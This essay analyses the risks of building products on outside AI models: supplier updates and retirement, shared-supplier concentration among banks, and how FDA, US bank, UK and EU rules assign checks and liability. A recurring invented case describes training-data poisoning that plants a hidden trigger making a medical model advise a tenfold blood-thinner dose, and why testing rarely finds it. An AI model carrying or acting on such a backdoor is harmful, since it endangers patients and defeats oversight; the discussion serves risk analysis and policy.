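Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested. Suppose the screening company has run 3,000 tests of its product without a failure, which puts the failure rate below 0.1%. If the supplier then replaces the underlying model, those results no longer apply to the product the company sells.

An update to Derm Foundation would make the company's existing tests out of date, and the company would also have to fit a new classifier before it had a working product to test. It fitted the current classifier to the old extractor's numbers, which will probably measure different things in a retrained extractor.

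The old results keep some value if the company can run both versions side by side. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs on which the versions disagree.

The company can measure disagreement on ordinary photographs without knowing the diagnoses. Suppose the versions disagree on 1% of the 20,000 patients in a year, or 200 people. In the worst case, the new version would miss all 180 melanomas that the old one found. But specialists would have to diagnose only those 200 patients, instead of all 20,000, to learn which version was right more often. The comparison is possible only while the old version is still running, so the developer needs enough notice from the supplier.

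According to the Bank of England's minutes, members of the AI Consortium discussed in February 2026 how little control firms have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. Members working on concentration risk also noted that firms may know little about update schedules or changes in a model's performance. The minutes don't include examples or the number of firms affected.

Firms also watch models least closely after purchase, when suppliers may change them. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 survey of British financial firms, human approval, review before deployment and vendor checks were widespread, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less common. A single thorough check protects a firm well against buying a bad model but leaves it exposed to bad updates.

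Retirement is harder to manage than an update because the developer cannot keep using the old version until it has finished testing a new one. It has to find a replacement by the supplier's deadline, and the replacement may come from another company and behave quite differently. A customer can lose access even faster if the supplier ends its contract or a government orders it to stop using the supplier. If the screening company runs a downloaded model file, the supplier cannot replace the model without the company's knowledge, but the company can still lose its licence.

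Refusing updates can also mean keeping a less accurate model. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. The new version did better at every site and every threshold in the study by Wong and colleagues. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the original's alarms were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's. Hospitals that stay with the original therefore get roughly twice as many alarms for each case they catch.

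A developer can deal with much of this in the contract by fixing the version, requiring notice of changes and requiring the supplier to keep the old version available during testing. Lewis Silkin lists model updates among the points that the survey shows firms increasingly focus on in negotiations. However, a small firm may have little power to insist on such terms, and a contract cannot keep the supplier's servers running if the supplier goes bankrupt.

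### How one fault can reach many firms

In the 2026 survey, the three largest suppliers of models over the internet accounted for 54% of reported relationships with such suppliers. For cloud computing, the three largest accounted for 79%. The corresponding shares in the Bank of England's 2024 survey were 44% and 73%, though the two surveys are not strictly comparable.

These percentages count relationships, so they do not show how many firms would stop working if one supplier failed. A firm that reports four model suppliers may use three of them for trivial tasks. A firm with two may be less protected than it thinks, because both suppliers may run on the same cloud. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving a cloud provider.

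Even if each firm chooses its supplier sensibly, many firms may end up exposed to the same failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 banks can either share one large supplier, which has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, or each use a different small supplier with a 3% chance. Each bank is safer with the large supplier, but if they all choose it, one failure would affect all 100 at once.

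| | One large supplier | 100 small suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails in a year | 1% | 3% |
| Average number of banks failing per year | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that all 100 fail in a year | 1% | Practically zero |
| Average harm if it rises with the number of failures | 1 | 3 |
| Average harm if it rises with the square of that number | 100 | About 12 |

If the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each failure, sharing the large supplier is better for everyone. But customers can often use another card or bank when one bank's payments stop, but not when all payments stop. The last row therefore assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, which makes sharing about eight times worse. The figure of 12 is too high because it is calculated as if failures in the same year happened on the same day.

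Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned that when thousands of firms use the same providers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", as Wraight reports. The Bank of England's November 2026 report on financial stability concluded that advances in frontier AI were helping to deepen interconnections through common technologies and providers.

Besides the risk of outages, a shared model can give many firms the same wrong answer while appearing to work normally. Customers may not notice, because they also rely on the supplier for assurance that the model works. According to Legal 500, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems. Firms that all accept one supplier's test report are relying on a single test, as the hospitals that accepted Epic's fact sheet did.

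### What one developer cannot fix

A single bank can keep a second supplier ready, but it cannot stop other banks from depending on the first. If it moves to a small supplier, it pays the whole cost and takes on a higher chance of failure, while the number of banks exposed to the large supplier falls only from 100 to 99. The bank also remains exposed to the large supplier through its customers and the banks it trades with.

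A bank's fallback supplier may also fail because too many other banks depend on it. A bank that tests its exit plan on its own learns only that it can switch to a second supplier when no other bank is switching. If 60 banks have chosen the same second supplier and all switch within an hour, that supplier may not have enough computing capacity to serve them all.

Switching off a model can also be safe for one firm but dangerous for many. Consortium members gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down a system and thereby blocks payments across the financial system. They also noted that shared weak points can cause failures at several firms even when those firms use different models, so variety among models would not be enough to prevent such failures.

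Firms could reduce some of these risks by working together. They could agree on which suppliers each would fall back on, or share what they know about the cloud services their models run on. No firm can trace these dependencies alone, because much of the information is in other firms' contracts. A Consortium workshop is already working with another industry group to make AI supply chains more transparent.

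### Whether large suppliers are safer

Supporters of large suppliers can reply that concentration also has benefits. A large supplier has many users to notice recurring faults, can afford specialist engineers and spare data centres, and can fix a fault for every customer with one repair. A bank that runs its own model has none of these advantages, and its failures are rarely reported in the news.

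The sepsis model partly supports this view. Epic's revision improved results at all four health systems, and achieving this alone would have taken each of them a great deal of work. But about three years after the revision was released, more than half of the organisations using either version still had the old one. A supplier that runs its model online can repair it for all customers overnight, although a bad update would reach them just as fast.

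If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the large supplier in the 100-bank example is the better choice only when its yearly chance of failure is below about 0.12%, roughly one twenty-fifth of a small supplier's 3%. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, any chance below 3% is enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about how reliable suppliers are and partly about how much worse it is for many firms to fail at once.

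Counting major outages will not soon show whether a supplier's chance of having one is below 0.12% a year. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 2,500 years of supplier operation without a major outage. Three suppliers would need more than 800 years to accumulate that record.

Smaller incidents are more common and could provide useful evidence much earlier. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Those reports would help most if they recorded the supplier, the model version, the cloud platform it ran on, how long the fault lasted, whether the fallback worked and which other firms had trouble at the same time. Regulators would need the same details for in-house models. They would also need to know how many systems of each kind are in use, because otherwise external models would look worse simply for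 being more common.

Even good incident reports would not show whether the exit plans would work if many firms used them at once. Testing that would require a planned exercise in which a large group of firms left the same supplier on the same day and counted how many could still serve their customers.

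## Who must show that the component is safe

Most British financial firms rely on their suppliers' assurances for important third-party systems, but the firms answer to the regulator when a system fails. Some people think responsibility should stay with the developer of the finished system, because only the developer knows what the system is for. Others want suppliers to share the responsibility, because only they know how they made the model.

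In an invented case, a company fine-tunes an open-weight language model to advise nurses on doses of a blood thinner. While the supplier was collecting training data, somebody planted pages on public websites that trained the model to multiply the dose by ten whenever a patient's notes mention a particular care home. Neither the supplier nor the company knows this. The product passes its tests and a hospital buys it. Months later, a nurse follows its advice for a resident of that care home, and the resident bleeds severely. The case combines two attacks that researchers have shown separately to be possible, using poisoned documents to plant a trigger and tampering to plant false medical facts.

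A legal system has to decide who should have looked for the fault and who compensates the patient, and these can be different companies.

### The case for making the developer answer

Whether a model is safe depends on what people use it for. The same language model could draft appointment letters for years without hurting anyone. Its supplier can't test it for every use that thousands of strangers might find, but the company knows which drug, patients and staff it will be used with. The company could also have added a short program that blocks any dose above the drug's usual maximum, which the supplier had no way to do. That program would have stopped the overdose even though nobody had found the planted fault.

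Epic's sepsis model supports the same argument even though no attacker was involved, because only a test on hospital patients could show how well it gave early warning of sepsis.

Holding one company responsible also helps the patient, who can file a claim without first working out whether the fault was in the supplier's weights, the company's tuning data or the hospital's records.

Making suppliers liable for every use might also leave developers with fewer models to choose from. A supplier that gives a model away can't raise the price to cover the risk, so it would have a reason to forbid medical uses or stop publishing weights. Google's terms already let it end a developer's licence if a regulator may treat Google as the manufacturer of the developer's device.

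### The case for making the supplier share the burden

The company in the example had almost no chance of finding the planted pages, because it never had the training data and random testing rarely finds a trigger. Making the company responsible for the model's origins would not give it access to that data. The supplier at least knows which websites it collected from, and could leave out pages that anyone can edit.

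Checking at the source is also cheaper when many developers use the same model. Suppose that 40 device makers build on it, that a planted fault would cost each of them $5 million, and that the supplier could lower the chance of such a fault from 2% to 1% by spending $1 million on better control of its data. These figures are illustrative. The expected benefit is

40 × $5 million × (0.02 − 0.01) = $2 million,

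so the money would be well spent. But if the device makers bear all the losses, the supplier gains nothing by spending it. Each device maker gains only $50,000, so none of them would pay the $1 million alone. If the supplier bore a share *s* of the losses, the spending would pay for itself when *s* × $2 million is more than $1 million, which means when the supplier bears over half.

Suppliers already have some reason to be careful, since an injured patient would bring bad publicity. A large customer can also demand a warranty, though a small firm that downloads a free model can't.

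Even a careful supplier might miss 250 planted documents among the billions it collects. It could more easily meet a duty to keep records and warn customers than a duty to guarantee a clean model. If the supplier later discovered the planted documents, a warning might still reach the hospital before the patient was hurt.

Only one of the two companies could set the dose limit, and only the other could control the training data. It therefore makes sense to assign each company the checks that only it can perform. Current rules mostly make the developer responsible for all the checks, while the supplier's help is either optional or required with many exceptions.

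### Medical devices in the United States

In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance followed years later.

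The agency starts from the position that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, and that testing the foundation model alone is not enough. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes how this might work. The maker would first run benchmarks chosen from ten areas, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses for a patient's weight and answering consistently when someone rewords a question. It would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, for example by running the device on real cases while hiding its answers from staff.

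The blood-thinner product would probably pass both stages, because its answers are normal unless the notes mention the care home. A hidden run at the hospital that treats the home's residents might expose the fault by luck.

The FDA is considering a voluntary "master file", through which a supplier would send confidential information about its model directly to the agency. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the supplier's permission. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what a file might contain, including the model's architecture, the provenance of its training data, known failures, results for different groups of patients and commitments about updates. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its device was safe and effective.

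Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to the FDA's handling of drug capsules, where the capsule manufacturer may not want to share its recipe with the drug company but the regulator needs to know it. The comparison explains the confidentiality well, but a reviewer learns more about a capsule from its recipe than about a model from a list of its data sources. Reading that the supplier had used "public web pages" would not help a reviewer find the care home.

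The device maker would not have to see the file either, so it might learn little of what the supplier tells the regulator, even though it is responsible for the device. Suppliers may also choose not to file. In one of its questions, the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file useful. Innolitics thinks suppliers could use openness to win medical customers. That is plausible for a company that sells access to its model, but less so for one that gives the model away and earns nothing from device makers.

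### Noticing a supplier's update

The FDA also asks how makers should detect and respond to changes in a supplier's model, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from recording the change in the maker's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before it takes effect. Makers can already get some planned changes approved in advance, but they can't easily describe a change that another company hasn't decided on yet.

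Existing quality rules help only partly. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative product may drift without any distinct change. A supplier's unannounced update creates a similar problem, because the maker may not know there is anything to check.

In 2024, Innolitics proposed that makers repeat a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes to a cloud-hosted model. Suppose the test draws 1,000 fresh questions from a large collection, the model normally answers 95% correctly, and the maker raises an alarm when the score falls below 93%. Chance alone would cause a false alarm a little less than once a year. If an update lowered the true rate to 90%, the maker would almost certainly notice the first night. If it lowered the rate to 94%, the chance of an alarm each night would be about 8%, so the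 maker would wait 12 nights on average for an alarm.

This could be an easy and useful safeguard against careless updates. It would not protect the patient in the example, because the care home does not appear in any test question. The company runs its own copy of an open-weight model anyway, so the supplier can't change it unnoticed.

The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this because it would save manufacturers money and catch failures that no earlier test could predict. The savings matter most to Innolitics's clients. Monitoring is a sound way to catch common errors, but it reveals a rare planted fault only after the fault has affected a patient, if at all. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers, and notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make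 this trade even though its guidance allows it.

### What commenters told the FDA

RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents both device makers and foundation-model suppliers. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to test devices on the specific tasks they are meant to perform, rather than for general "competency", and to develop the tests with industry and standards bodies.

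Testing by task suits the blood-thinner product, which does only one job. It also keeps attention on the finished device, which the developer must show is safe. The Chamber supports the FDA's proposal to grade risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, but it worries about sharp boundaries between grades. Such boundaries might lead manufacturers to design products to qualify for a grade with easier requirements without making them safer.

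Some of the disagreement predates the paper. In April 2025, an industry group asked the FDA to clarify what it expects of devices built on other companies' foundation models (CTA, 2025). In another consultation, the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new monitoring requirements, according to Healthcare Dive. For monitoring to make up for weaker evidence before sale, manufacturers will have to accept more monitoring than AdvaMed wanted.

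American law is also unclear about who would pay the injured patient. In October 2026 the American Medical Association warned that doctors may be blamed for AI they could not oversee or overrule, and that patients may be unable to recover damages, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. A draft Senate bill, the PATIENT AI Act, would require a public meeting to recommend how to divide liability among developers, manufacturers, hospitals and others, but would not divide it itself. The bill would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). Rolling review might make supplier updates easier to handle.

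### Banks in the United States and Britain

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. Under the new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), a bank that buys a model should validate it, using its own staff or outside experts. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and document any changes it makes to the model to suit its business.

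The regulators acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but they apply the same principles to bought models. For some models, they accept that comparing them with other models may be more practical than studying the underlying theory. This gives a bank a way to validate a model it can't inspect, but the comparison can't rule out a planted fault.

SR 26-2 is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They aimed it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need.

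A bank that buys a fraud detector built on decision trees therefore has official guidance on how to check it. If the bank fine-tuned the language model from the example to read payment instructions, the guidance would not cover that model, although the bank would understand it less and depend more on the supplier's work. Excluding such models may be sensible while the technology changes quickly, but it leaves banks to set their own standards for the models they are least able to build or inspect.

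Britain has begun to supervise some suppliers directly. On 10 July 2026 it designated AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle as the first "critical third parties" to its financial system. techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes this as the first time British financial regulators have supervised companies outside finance. The regime is mainly meant to keep services running, which matters because so many firms share the same few cloud companies. It would not lead anyone to search a model for a planted fault, even if the model ran on one of those companies' servers.

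A government plan published the same month recommends assessing "critical AI and cloud providers" for the regime. techUK thinks this might eventually bring companies that make frontier models under the regime, though the plan does not propose this.

The plan also proposes a voluntary assurance scheme for AI suppliers. A qualified assessor would examine a supplier against agreed standards and issue a certificate, which regulators could accept as evidence that a bank had done its basic checks. Suppose 100 banks each use five suppliers from the same group of ten. If every bank checks its own suppliers, they carry out 500 assessments, while the scheme would need ten. The assessors could then examine each supplier much more closely, and a supplier might show an assessor records that it would not show 100 customers.

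The drawback is that a fault the assessor missed would go undetected at all 100 banks. A certificate also wouldn't show whether the model suits a particular bank's customers. The scheme would help most if banks used the time they saved to test the model in their own systems, but a bank may be tempted to treat the certificate as the only check it needs. techUK's own members could also use a certificate to win business.

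### The EU's AI Act

European law gives suppliers binding duties, with large exceptions for open-source models. The EU's AI Act counts AI in a medical device as high-risk when the device needs an outside body's approval under EU safety law. The company selling the blood-thinner product would normally be the "provider" of a high-risk system. Article 15 requires it to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. This covers the attack in the example, but the company responsible for detecting it has never seen the supplier's data.

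Article 25 should help, because it requires a provider and the supplier of a component to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The supplier can still protect its trade secrets. Anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks.

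The supplier in the example made a general-purpose model, so the exemption does not cover it. But the company downloaded the model without speaking to the supplier, and it's unclear how the two would make a written agreement. A licence might count as one, though a typical open-source licence doesn't oblige the supplier to help.

Article 53 applies to suppliers of general-purpose models whatever their customers do with them.

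| Supplier's duty under Article 53 | Does an open-source supplier have to meet it? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | No, unless the model poses "systemic risk" |
| Give developers information about the model's abilities and limits | No, unless the model poses "systemic risk" |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

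The models that pose systemic risk are broadly the most capable ones. A supplier of a smaller open-source model would therefore owe the company no information about the model's limits. The public summary would be too general to reveal a few hundred planted web pages.

A downloadable model is exempt only if its licence lets people use, change and share it freely, and the supplier publishes its weights, its architecture and information about its use. Google's terms for its health models let Google restrict use, so those models would probably not qualify. Derm Foundation may also be too specialised to be a general-purpose model. If so, Article 53 would not apply to it at all, and the skin-cancer company would have to rely on Article 25.

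A developer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model rarely becomes the supplier of a new one. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which a small device maker would not reach.

Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 15 and 25. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, the blood-thinner company must manage its risks under the existing medical-device rules and has no right under Article 25 to the supplier's help.

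### Due diligence on components

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected products, addresses components more directly. From 11 December 2027, Article 13 will require manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that a third-party component does not compromise the security of the finished product. This duty extends to free open-source components that nobody supplies commercially. The Act's preamble lists suitable checks, such as whether the component receives regular security updates and whether public databases list any flaws in it. Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials.

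These checks work well for known flaws in ordinary software, but they would not reveal a planted fault that nobody had reported. Still, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains it, so one company's discovery could protect others that use the same model.

The Act does not apply to the blood-thinner product, because medical devices have their own rules, but it would apply to a company that built the same model into a waterworks controller. The operators buying that controller would also have government advice to demand details of any AI from their vendors.

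### Who pays the patient

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient would not have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. The manufacturer would owe the same compensation even if a saboteur helped cause the injury.

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so volunteers who published the model would not have to pay. Courts will have to decide whether the exemption covers a company that gives its model away to attract customers for its cloud service. A licence cannot take away the patient's right to claim, but it can affect whether the device maker later recovers money from the supplier.

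The outcome depends on how the fault got into the product.

| How the fault got in | Who could most easily have stopped it | Whom the patient could sue |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal published an altered copy of the model | The device maker, by checking the file against the supplier's signature | The device maker |
| Somebody poisoned a commercial supplier's training data | The supplier | The device maker and probably the supplier |
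| Somebody poisoned the training data of a volunteer project | The volunteers, if they had the means | The device maker |
| Somebody poisoned the device maker's own tuning data | The device maker | The device maker |

The patient could also sue the saboteur in each case, but would have to find them first. The device maker appears in every row, which helps the patient if the company has enough money or insurance. In the third row, the device maker may have to pay all the damages for a fault it could not realistically have found.

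A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may exclude this defence in some cases. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so the company can't plead that it lacked the staff or money. A court might find that the planted pages were discoverable because anyone could have read them, or it might accept that no known method would reliably have found the fault in the finished model. If both the device maker and the supplier succeeded with this defence, the patient would bear the loss.

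Proof is another obstacle. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that when a device uses another company's opaque model, it is hard to tell whether an error came from the device itself. Under the Directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must also do so when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

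A tenfold overdose may well count as an obvious malfunction, but a melanoma missed by the skin-cancer screener would not, because even an untampered screener misses some. That patient can get compensation under liability law only if somebody connects the missed cancer to the model.

This also weakens the incentive to prevent such faults. In the earlier calculation, the supplier could prevent $2 million of expected losses by spending $1 million. If only one planted fault in 100 were discovered, a supplier liable for every discovered loss would avoid $20,000 in expected liability by spending the $1 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives suppliers little reason to look for faults that resemble ordinary errors, so patients depend more on whatever checks the law requires before a product goes on sale.
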